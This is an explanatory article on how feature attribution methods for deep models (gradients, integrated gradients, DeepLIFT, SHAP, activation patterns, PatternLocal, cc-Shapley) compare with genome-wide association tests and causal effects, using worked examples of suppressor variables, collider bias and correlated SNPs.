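# Checking the feature attributions of deep models against known associations and causes

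## What attributions, association tests and causal effects measure

Feature attribution methods in machine learning score each input of a trained model by how much it contributes to the model's output. Researchers developed these methods to inspect models, for instance to find the pixels that led an image classifier to its label. Many scientists now also want to use them to identify the genes, brain regions or clinical measurements that matter for a disease. That use needs stronger evidence, because a model can predict well from inputs that have no influence on the disease.

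Attributions are hard to check in genetics because nobody knows all the genetic variants that affect a disease. A single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) is a position in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. A person carries zero, one or two copies of the rarer letter, so a genome can be written as a row of 0s, 1s and 2s. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained deep neural networks to predict height from more than half a million SNPs, using data from about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British biomedical database. They then ranked the SNPs with four attribution methods. No complete list of the SNPs that affect height exists to check these rankings against, even though height is among the best-studied human traits.

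### How the attribution methods work

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the network's output for one person and $x_j$ is that person's genotype at SNP $j$. The simplest score is the gradient, also known as saliency:

$$A_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed using the gradient to score pixels in image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is approximately linear near any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation. They kept only the absolute value. For a SNP, the gradient is the rate at which the prediction would change if the genotype value rose by a tiny amount. Real genotypes change in whole steps, so the score describes the slope of the fitted function rather than a change that could happen in a person.

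A slope can also be zero where the feature matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of the features. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature moved:

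$$A_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the input moves by 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in output. With many features, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, an analyst replaces the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the path.

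Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms, properties they thought every attribution should have. One axiom requires that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical attributions. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients satisfies the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved new uniqueness results under other sets of axioms. For a scientist, it matters more that the axioms concern only the function $f$ and its inputs, not the outcome or the data, so a method can satisfy them all and still give a high score to a SNP with no link to the disease.

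DeepLIFT also works with differences from a reference, but in finite steps. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the reference input through the network and record the activation of every unit. They do the same for the actual input and take the differences. The contributions $C$ of the inputs must add up to the difference in output:

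$$\sum_j C_{\Delta x_j \Delta y} = \Delta y$$

Dividing a contribution by the change in its input gives a multiplier, $m = C_{\Delta x \Delta y}/\Delta x$, which acts as a slope between two distant points. Multipliers combine across layers much as derivatives do in the chain rule, so one backward pass gives all the scores. In the flat-function example, the multiplier is 1/2 and the score is again 1. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that finite slopes do not in general obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different DeepLIFT scores.

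SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. For $d$ features,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of features without $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ have known values. The formula describes a simple procedure. Reveal the features one by one in random order, note how far the expected output moves when feature $j$ appears, and average over all orders. For a linear model with independent features the result is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$: the weight times the distance of the feature from its mean. Half a million SNPs rule out the exact sum, so analysts use approximations. Gradient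 SHAP, one of the four methods that Reynolds and Pan applied, estimates the scores from gradients at random points between the input and a sample of baselines.

A model's expected output when some features are unknown has two common definitions, which give different results when features are correlated. The unconditional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version fills them in based on the known ones. If two SNPs always occur together and a model uses only the first, the unconditional version gives the first SNP all the credit, but the conditional version divides the credit equally because knowing either SNP reveals the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a dispute among specialists about which version to prefer and ask every study to state which one it used. In genetic data, where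 neighbouring SNPs are nearly always correlated, the choice can determine which SNP ranks highest.

Permutation importance differs from all of these because it uses the true outcomes. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a version that they call model reliance:

$$MR_j = \frac{\text{expected loss with feature } j \text{ scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the data intact}}$$

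Scrambling a feature gives each person somebody else's value, which keeps the feature's distribution but removes its connection with the outcome. A score of 1 means that scrambling leaves the model's error unchanged, and a score of 2 means that it doubles the error. The score is calculated over the whole dataset and is not defined for a single person.

### Baselines and global scores

When an attribution method compares an input with a baseline, changing the baseline can change the scores completely. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct because they compare the input with different baselines.

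Some fields have an obvious baseline to represent the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition. For models that take raw DNA sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues use either the background frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of each sequence. A SNP has no blank state, because everyone has some genotype at every position. Reynolds and Pan set each SNP to its most common value in the training data and used this baseline for every method that needs one. With a single fixed baseline, Gradient SHAP estimates the same quantity as integrated gradients, so near-identical rankings from the two would not be independent confirmation.

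With the common-genotype baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also give a SNP a score of exactly zero in anyone who has its most common genotype, because that person does not differ from the baseline there. If the rarer letter makes up 5% of copies in the population, this applies to about 90% of people. Suppose a linear network puts the same weight $w$ on two SNPs, one whose rarer letter makes up 5% of copies and one whose rarer letter makes up 20%. The average absolute score will be $0.1|w|$ for the first and $0.4|w|$ for the second, while saliency gives both $|w|$.

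To rank SNPs, an analyst has to turn scores for single people into one global score. Reynolds and Pan average the absolute values over the $N$ people in the test set:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |A_{ij}|$$

In a plain average, positive and negative scores would cancel. The population average of the linear SHAP score $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$ is zero by definition, however large the weight. Averaging absolute values prevents this but removes the sign, so the global score no longer shows whether the rarer letter raises or lowers the prediction. It also does not distinguish a SNP that always raises the prediction from one that raises it in some people and lowers it in others, depending on their other variants. Random errors no longer cancel either, so a SNP that contributes only noise still gets a positive score, and the ranking has no natural cutoff.

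### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) starts from the same table of genotypes and uses no network. After removing unreliable SNPs, the analyst fits a separate regression for each one. In *Personalized polygenic profiling based on the genetic architecture of lipid metabolism* (2026), a study of blood fats in the Russian population, the regression is

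$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_c C + \beta_g G$$

where $Y$ is the trait, $G$ is the genotype at the SNP under test and $C$ holds the covariates: age, sex, body-mass index and ten measures of ancestry. For a disease, which a person either has or does not have, geneticists use logistic regression instead. They did so in *Genome-wide association study of actinic keratosis identifies new susceptibility loci* (2022), on a skin condition, with age, sex and ten ancestry measures as covariates.

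The ancestry measures are principal components, axes that summarise the main patterns of genetic difference among the participants. They guard against a common source of false hits. If people of one ancestry carry a letter more often and also have more of the disease because of diet or medical care, the letter will correlate with the disease without any biological link. Reynolds and Pan included no ancestry covariates in their GWAS or in their networks. They removed the effects of age and sex from height beforehand and kept only participants who identified as white British, which reduces the ancestry problem. But ancestry also varies within Britain, and any remaining signal could enter both the attributions and the association results, making them agree on a false hit.

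For each SNP, the regression yields an estimated effect and its standard error. If the SNP has no association, the square of their ratio follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. This distribution gives the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance. At the ordinary cut-off of 0.05, testing half a million SNPs with no association would produce about 25,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, the threshold that *Replication of HLA class II locus association with susceptibility to podoconiosis* (2021) used to account for multiple testing. That corresponds to a chi-square of about 29.7, or an effect nearly 5.5 standard errors from zero. The threshold equals 0.05 divided by one million, and studies that test many more SNPs still use it. The course page *Genome-wide association studies* explains that dividing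 by the full number would overcorrect because tests on neighbouring SNPs are not independent.

Geneticists call the correlation between SNPs linkage disequilibrium (LD). A new mutation arises on one chromosome, with a particular set of DNA letters around it. Over the generations, recombination, the exchange of chromosome segments when egg and sperm cells form, separates the mutation from distant letters, while nearby letters are mostly inherited with it. The usual measure of LD is $r^2$, the squared correlation between two SNPs, which runs from 0 to 1.

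LD spreads one signal over many SNPs. If a single SNP in a region affects the trait, the expected chi-square at a neighbour is roughly $r^2$ times the value at the causal SNP. If the causal SNP has a chi-square of 100, a neighbour with $r^2 = 0.8$ has an expected value of about 80, and one with $r^2 = 0.3$ has about 30, just over the threshold. The study of actinic keratosis therefore names one lead SNP, the most significant within a window of two million letters. It then adds the lead SNP to the regression as a covariate and tests whether any neighbour still has a significant association. This separates marginal association, the dependence between one SNP and the trait when the analyst ignores all other SNPs, from conditional association, the dependence that remains once other SNPs are held fixed.

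The lead SNP may be only the best-measured neighbour of a causal variant, which may not be in the dataset. According to the review *Advancing Risk Gene Discovery Across the Allele Frequency Spectrum* (2025), GWAS signals from common variants can implicate regions but rarely pinpoint causal variants. Fine-mapping uses LD patterns to weigh the candidates within a region, but it does not always identify the causal variant. In *Ancestry-specific and multi-ancestry genome-wide association studies of restless legs syndrome* (2026), the lead SNP at the gene *MEIS1* was rs113851554. Fine-mapping across ancestries assigned a probability of 1 to a different SNP, rs11679120, whose $r^2$ with the lead is 0.80. Yet in the European data, rs11679120 was no longer significant once the regression included the lead SNP. An attribution method that favoured either SNP would agree with one of these analyses and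 contradict the other.

### Three questions with different answers

Attributions, association tests and causal effects measure different things. An attribution is meant to describe what the model computes, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes that computation, whether or not the model is right about the world. A GWAS tests whether genetic variants are associated with the outcome in the data. A causal effect is the change in the outcome that would follow from changing the feature itself.

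A small calculation shows how much these measures can differ. In this example, two SNPs, A and B, have a correlation of 0.9, and the genotypes and the trait are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Only A affects the trait, and each unit of A adds 0.02 to it. In 300,000 people, the expected GWAS chi-square is about 120 for A and 97 for B, so both are clear hits. The next step is to compare three models of the trait, using saliency as the attribution.

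| Model | Score for A | Score for B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02·A | 0.02 | 0 | 0.99960 |
| 0.018·B | 0 | 0.018 | 0.99968 |
| 0.01·A + 0.01·B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99962 |

All the scores are perfectly faithful. The models predict almost equally well, and a test set of 33,000 people, about the size that Reynolds and Pan used, is too small to tell them apart reliably. Both SNPs are marginally associated with the trait, but only A is conditionally associated with it, and only a change in A would change the trait. An analyst who happened to train the model based on B would get scores that describe that model correctly but identify the wrong SNP. Training choices influence which model emerges. A penalty on squared weights, which Reynolds and Pan also applied, favours the third model because that model spreads the same signal over two smaller weights.

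To account for this multiplicity, Fisher and colleagues look at all models in a class whose accuracy is close to that of a reference model, and report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among them. The evidence that a feature is important in the data is stronger if every good model needs it than if one model happens to use it. For B in the example, the lowest reliance would be zero. The approach suits linear and kernel models, but Fisher and colleagues left the computation for neural networks as an open problem.

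The gap can be wider than in this example. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe suppressor variables, features that improve a prediction by removing noise from another feature and may have no association with the outcome. They argue that no attribution can be interpreted without knowing how the data arose, since the same weight can reflect a signal in one dataset and a correction for noise in another. This is a strong objection to reading attributions as discoveries, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which inputs a model would predict worse without.

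Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about the source of the data, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions. The unconditional form of SHAP is also called "interventional", which can mislead, because the intervention replaces a number in the model's input and changes nothing about the patient. In genetics, reverse causation cannot explain an association between a disease and an inherited genotype, because the disease cannot alter the genotype. It can explain associations in brain scans and clinical records. A symptom may be an excellent predictor of the condition that produces it, but as Haufe and colleagues observe, treating the symptom need not affect the condition.

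### Which checks bear on which question

The most common tests of attributions examine only the model. An analyst deletes or scrambles the highest-ranked features and measures how much the prediction worsens. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests because altered inputs can look unlike anything in the training data, which may by itself lower the score. Haufe and colleagues object that a suppressor passes these tests because removing it harms the prediction, even though it carries no information about the outcome by itself. In the calculation above, B would pass in the second model simply because that model uses no other feature.

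To learn about the world from attributions, researchers need to compare them with features whose link to the outcome is known from other evidence. If the two don't match, the model may not have learned the signal, or the attribution method may have misrepresented what the model learned. Accuracy on new data helps to distinguish these explanations, though one weak SNP among half a million barely affects it. The main kinds of check use known features from different sources, so they can address different questions.

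| Check | What researchers do | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Specify a simple data source and model completely, then derive the scores by hand | High scores imply association, in data that meet the assumptions |
| Planted signals | Put features with a chosen link to the outcome into the data | The model and method together recover associations of that kind and strength; causes only if the researchers generated the outcome from the features |
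| Error control | Add fake features, either shuffled copies (decoys) or knockoffs, which also keep the correlations of the real ones, and count how many rank high | Most top-ranked features have some association; with knockoffs, an association beyond that of their neighbours |
| Comparison with association results | Set the ranking beside GWAS hits or group statistics from real data | The method finds associations that conventional tests also find; a feature missing from those results may be an error or a discovery |
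| Experiments | Change the feature itself, for instance one letter of DNA in living cells, and measure the result | A causal effect on what the experiment measured, which may be the activity of a gene and not the disease |

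## Features a model uses although they have no association with the outcome

The theoretical check needs no real data. Haufe and colleagues carry it out with two features and an outcome $Z$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$X = aZ + H, \qquad a = (1, 0)$$

The two features are $X_1 = Z + H_1$ and $X_2 = H_2$, where $Z$ is the outcome and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise terms with variances $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and correlation $c$. The second feature contains only noise, so on its own it predicts the outcome no better than chance.

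### Why the best model uses an uninformative feature

The second feature helps all the same, because its noise resembles the noise in the first. If $c$ is positive, a high $X_2$ suggests that noise has pushed $X_1$ up as well. The expected size of that push is $c(s_1/s_2)X_2$, and the best linear model subtracts it:

$$f(x) = x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

At $c = 0.8$, the model gives the uninformative feature $X_2$ a weight of −1.01 and the informative feature $X_1$ a weight of 1. Subtracting the weighted $X_2$ from $X_1$ reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to $0.8(1 - c^2) = 0.288$. This raises accuracy from 86.8% with $X_1$ alone to 96.9% with both features. $X_2$ is a pure suppressor because it improves accuracy only by removing noise from $X_1$.

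Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, although both sexes get the disease equally often. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for each sex. A clinician who sees that sex influences the model may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

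Suppressors can also occur among SNPs. Suppose the causal variant is missing from the dataset. SNP T has a correlation of 0.5 with it, and SNP B has a correlation of 0.5 with T but none with the causal variant. B then has no association with the trait, so a GWAS should not detect it. Yet the best linear model gives B a negative weight half the size of T's, because B accounts for variation in T that is unrelated to the causal variant. Adding B raises the share of the causal variant's variance that the model explains from 25% to 33%.

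### Which attributions inherit the weight

For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so saliency scores the two features in the example almost equally. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many other methods and shows that most of them also assign importance to the suppressor. The table shows the attributions from several methods for a case with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = -0.5$, where the model's output is 1.01. The row for permutation importance instead gives ratios of error rates over the whole population.

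| Method | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1.01 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero; unconditional SHAP | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Permutation importance | 16 | 6.1 |

Even conditional SHAP gives the suppressor $X_2$ a nonzero score. When the procedure reveals $X_2$ first, the expected output doesn't change, because $X_1$ rises with $X_2$ on average by exactly the amount that the model subtracts. When it reveals $X_2$ second, the value shows how much of $X_1$ was noise, so the output changes, and this change remains in the score after averaging over both orders.

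LIME, another common method, has the same problem. It alters one input many times and fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs. When the original model is linear, LIME roughly recovers its weights.

Ignoring low scores doesn't solve the problem either, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature, as Wilming and colleagues point out. This ratio partly reflects the units of measurement. If the analyst rescales both features to a standard deviation of 1, the suppressor's weight in the main example falls to 53% of the informative feature's, and with only these two features, no choice of variances can raise it above 100%. But in data with many features, a strong suppressor can outrank features that are weakly associated with the outcome.

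All these scores pass tests of faithfulness. Deleting $X_2$ from the model lowers its accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%. Shuffling $X_2$ across examples lowers it to 80.9%, below the accuracy of a model that never had the feature, because the model now subtracts another example's noise.

### Collider bias in a test for diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which the suppressor is an everyday quantity. A doctor measures blood glucose to find out whether a patient has diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose value is

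$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for people with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this invented population, 15% of people have diabetes. Breakfasts contain 60 grams of carbohydrate on average, with a standard deviation of 25, and people with diabetes eat the same breakfasts as everyone else.

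A doctor measures a patient's glucose at 125. If the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrate, the expected value is 109 for a healthy person and 149 for a person with diabetes. The measured value is closer to 109, and Bayes' rule gives a 3.4% probability of diabetes. If the patient ate 10 grams, the expected values are 89 and 129, and the probability is 99.1%. If the doctor doesn't know how much carbohydrate the patient ate, the probability is about 7%.

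Carbohydrate therefore has no marginal association with diabetes but a very strong one conditional on glucose. Glucose is a collider, a variable that two others influence. Among people with the same glucose value, those who ate a small breakfast are more likely to have diabetes, because a large breakfast could explain the value without it. Statisticians call this kind of association collider bias. In the first example, $X_1$ is the collider, because both the outcome and the noise influence it.

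Shapley values calculated from the true probabilities are misleading here. For the patient who ate 10 grams, the probability is 84 percentage points above the average of 15%. If the procedure reveals breakfast first, the probability doesn't change, and glucose then adds all 84 points. If it reveals glucose first, the probability falls by 8 points, and breakfast then adds 92. Averaged over the two orders, breakfast gets 46 points and glucose gets 38, even though breakfast has no association with diabetes. Across many patients, larger breakfasts get lower scores, so a reader could conclude that eating more carbohydrate protects against diabetes.

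### The statistical association property

The statistical association property (SAP) rules out such results. As Haufe and colleagues define it, an attribution method has the SAP if any statistically significant non-zero importance for a single feature indicates that the feature is associated with the outcome:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". A method with the SAP may still give a score of zero to features that are associated with the outcome, and a feature with a nonzero score need not be a cause of the outcome.

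Haufe and colleagues argue that people already assume the SAP when they use attributions for the usual purposes. In scientific discovery, researchers treat a gene with a high score as a candidate for experiments because they take the score as a sign that the gene is related to the disease. If the method also gives high scores to unrelated genes, the score alone does not justify the experiment.

A doctor may reject a model because it relies on a feature unrelated to the disease, although the model may be using that feature correctly to remove noise. In a hiring model, a high attribution score for sex does not show whether the model discriminates or removes differences between the sexes from another measurement to make its output independent of sex.

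The argument is convincing when someone treats a score as evidence about the world, but the SAP is a weak guarantee in practice. SNPs near a causal variant are associated with the trait through LD, so a method can have the SAP and still highlight the wrong SNP. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors are rarely completely independent of the outcome. In a study of 300,000 people, a tiny association can be statistically significant, so a feature can satisfy the requirement even though nearly all of its score comes from removing noise.

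### True to the model or true to the data

Defenders of the usual methods can reply that the scores in these examples are correct. The model subtracts 1.01 times the second feature, so changing that feature changes the output. A method that gave that feature a score of zero would describe the model wrongly. On this view, an attribution should be true to the model, and how the model's inputs relate to the outcome is a separate question.

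Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, support this view with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real properties from the numbers entered into a program. In the world, the outcome may cause the features, as diabetes causes high glucose, but a program's inputs always cause its output. To measure one input's influence, the analyst should therefore set it to a chosen value without adjusting the others to match, as in unconditional SHAP. They reject conditional SHAP because it can give credit to a feature the model does not use.

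Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between unconditional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using American health survey data on 25,535 people. Unconditional SHAP gave no credit to body-mass index, which the model had no access to, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the other features. They suggest that conditional SHAP could therefore reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

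"True to the Model or True to the Data?" illustrates truth to the model with a bank that has to tell rejected applicants what to change. The experiment used a logistic regression trained to predict defaults on loans from the site LendingClub, and replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. Replacing the features ranked highest by the unconditional scores lowered the predicted risk much more than replacing those ranked highest by the conditional scores. This result was nearly certain in advance, because in a logistic regression the unconditional score equals the change in the log odds that the replacement produces. The result also concerns only the model's prediction, and the same changes might not affect the applicant's actual chance of repaying the loan.

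As an example of attribution that is true to the data, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than unconditional SHAP at every position in the ranking, because it also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. Using an elastic net instead of the Lasso can have a similar effect, because this kind of regression spreads weight over correlated genes before any attribution method is applied.

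This experiment could not reveal the problem with suppressors. The simulated response depended only on measured genes and independent noise, so the ideal model had no noise to remove. When suppressors exist, conditional SHAP gives them nonzero attributions, such as the score of 0.24 in the table and the 46 points for breakfast. A method that is "true to the data" in this sense accounts for the correlations among the features, but that does not guarantee the SAP.

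Conditional Shapley values are also harder to use in practice because the analyst has to estimate how every set of features depends on the others, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out.

The two sides disagree less about scientific use than they appear to. Chen and colleagues recommend attributions that are true to the model when the aim is to explain the model, but say that biologists searching for genes do not care about any particular model. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses. On either view, a high score does not prove an association. A suppressor can still be worth finding, because it may show how to improve a measurement. For example, breakfast affects glucose, so it makes sense to test patients before they eat, even though eating breakfast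 is not associated with diabetes.

### Activation patterns

Stefan Haufe and other researchers proposed the first remedy in 2014, for linear models of brain activity. Instead of asking how the output changes with a feature, they ask how the feature varies with the output. The result is the activation pattern:

$$A_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(X_j, f(X)\big)$$

For a linear model, this amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the two-feature example, the suppressor's correlation with the noise in $X_1$ contributes $c s_1 s_2$ to its covariance with the output, and the model's subtraction of the suppressor contributes $-c s_1 s_2$. These terms cancel, so the suppressor gets zero. The informative feature gets 1.29.

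The cancellation happens only if the model removes the noise completely, and a penalty on large weights can stop it from doing so. If the penalty shrinks the suppressor's weight from −1.01 to −0.7, the suppressor's pattern is 0.16 and the informative feature's is 1.45. The suppressor then still gets a small false score. Other networks trained with such penalties, including those of Reynolds and Pan, could have the same problem.

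Activation patterns also lose much of the information the model adds. In an unpenalised least-squares regression, a feature's covariance with the model's output over the training data equals its covariance with the outcome. An analyst could calculate the covariance with the outcome without a model, and a GWAS essentially tests it one SNP at a time. The pattern then shares the GWAS's weakness of giving high scores to all the neighbours of a causal SNP.

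### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to networks whose behaviour differs from one input to another. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the network around one case, for instance from LIME or the gradient. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those that resemble the case, and calculates

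$$A_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the output of the linear approximation and $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. The formula uses the approximation's output instead of the true outcome so that the scores still describe the model.

They demonstrate it with two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the outcome depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. The best model removes the disturbance and multiplies the results:

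$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

The gradient of this function with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which is almost never zero. In PatternLocal, the three features contribute to the covariance of $x_3$ with the output in proportion to $s_2$, $-s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. These contributions add up to zero, so PatternLocal assigns no attribution to the suppressor $x_3$.

This example also shows a limit of the SAP. None of the three features has a marginal association with the outcome, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter only in combination. Under a strict reading of the SAP, none of them should receive a score, but PatternLocal still assigns scores to $x_1$ and $x_2$, which carry the signals.

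The derivation uses the covariances of the whole population. If the method uses only examples very close to the case, the correlations between features almost disappear and the pattern reverts to the original weights. The analyst must therefore choose a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the noise is shared but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold.

Gjølbye and colleagues also require representative training data near each case, and features that mean roughly the same thing in every example. Aligned brain scans meet the second requirement, but ordinary photographs often do not, because an object can appear anywhere in the picture. PatternLocal did better than most other methods on image benchmarks with planted signals. SNPs meet the second requirement because their positions are fixed, but with half a million of them, no two unrelated people are close enough to meet the first.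 The analyst would first have to reduce the number of features.

### Shapley values with causal context

Martin and Haufe take a different approach and use knowledge of what causes what. Their cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context", keep the averaging over sets of features but change what happens to the features already in the set $S$. The ordinary calculation observes their values. The new one imagines that somebody has set them from outside, which causal theory writes as $do(S)$:

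$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

If somebody set a patient's glucose to 125 directly, the value would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate would then give no information about the disease, so carbohydrate gets a score of zero. Glucose keeps its 38 points, which include the benefit of knowing how much the patient ate. The two scores no longer add up to the full difference of 84 points, because the scoring treats the feature under study differently from its context.

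Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley has the SAP if the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, accounts for every independence in the data. Collider bias can also distort the scores of real causes. In a second simulated example, a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes and also affects two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made it look as if a high index lowers the risk, but cc-Shapley gave the correct direction.

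Several earlier causal versions of Shapley values do not solve the breakfast problem. Some count only causes of the outcome, so they give zero to glucose, an effect of diabetes, as well as to carbohydrate. Another measures effects on the model's output and still wrongly gives carbohydrate a negative score. cc-Shapley avoids both errors by allowing any association for the feature under study but only interventions for the others.

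The method needs a correct causal graph with no hidden common causes. In a test on real data, Martin and Haufe used the levels of eight proteins whose causal relations biologists had already mapped. Researchers looking for unknown causes rarely have such a map, and those who do already know much of what the attributions were supposed to reveal. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, each has more than 500,000 possible contexts, and the basic method fits two models for each context. Because these models describe the data rather than an existing network, the scores do not show what that network computes.

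The assumption about hidden causes is especially hard to satisfy for genetic data. Disease cannot change an inherited genotype, so if the data contained every relevant variant and no other common causes were missing, setting a SNP and observing it would give the same prediction, and the cc-Shapley values would equal the ordinary ones. In the earlier example, SNP B became a suppressor because the dataset lacked the causal variant, and that same omission violates the assumption cc-Shapley needs.

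## Associated features that receive little attribution, and interactions that association tests miss

A feature with a strong association with the outcome can get a low score because the model takes the same information from another feature. This is the opposite of a suppressor, which can get a high score with no association. In a GWAS, a SNP that has a correlation of 0.9 with a neighbouring causal SNP has about 81% of the causal SNP's expected chi-square, so both can be clear hits. A model that contains both SNPs can take the shared signal from either one, so the other may get a low score.

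### How correlated SNPs share credit

Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, shows how a model can divide the signal. Let both genotypes have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the true weights be $\beta = (1, 0)$, so that only the first SNP affects the trait. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ and unlimited data, the fitted weights are

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\beta = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.9\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.48\\ 0.31\end{pmatrix}$$

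where $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix of the SNPs. The non-causal SNP gets about two thirds of the causal SNP's weight. These weights are also the saliency scores.

The penalty shrinks the difference between the two weights more than their sum, because the SNPs nearly always vary together and the prediction therefore depends only weakly on the difference. Ridge regression keeps 79% of the true sum but only 17% of the true difference. As the penalty grows, the ratio of the two weights approaches 0.9, the ratio of their marginal associations. A heavily penalised linear model therefore ranks correlated SNPs much as a GWAS does, and agreement between the two rankings is weak evidence about which SNP is causal.

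Credit splitting can also push a strong signal down the ranking. Suppose ten SNPs are exact copies and together add 0.02 to the trait per unit, while a SNP elsewhere adds 0.005. A ridge model with a small penalty gives each copy a weight of about 0.002, so the lone SNP outranks all ten. But in a GWAS of 300,000 people, each copy has an expected chi-square of about 120, while the lone SNP has one of about 8, far below the threshold for detection. Adding up the copies' weights restores the right order, so it makes sense to compare scores for blocks of correlated SNPs as well as for single SNPs.

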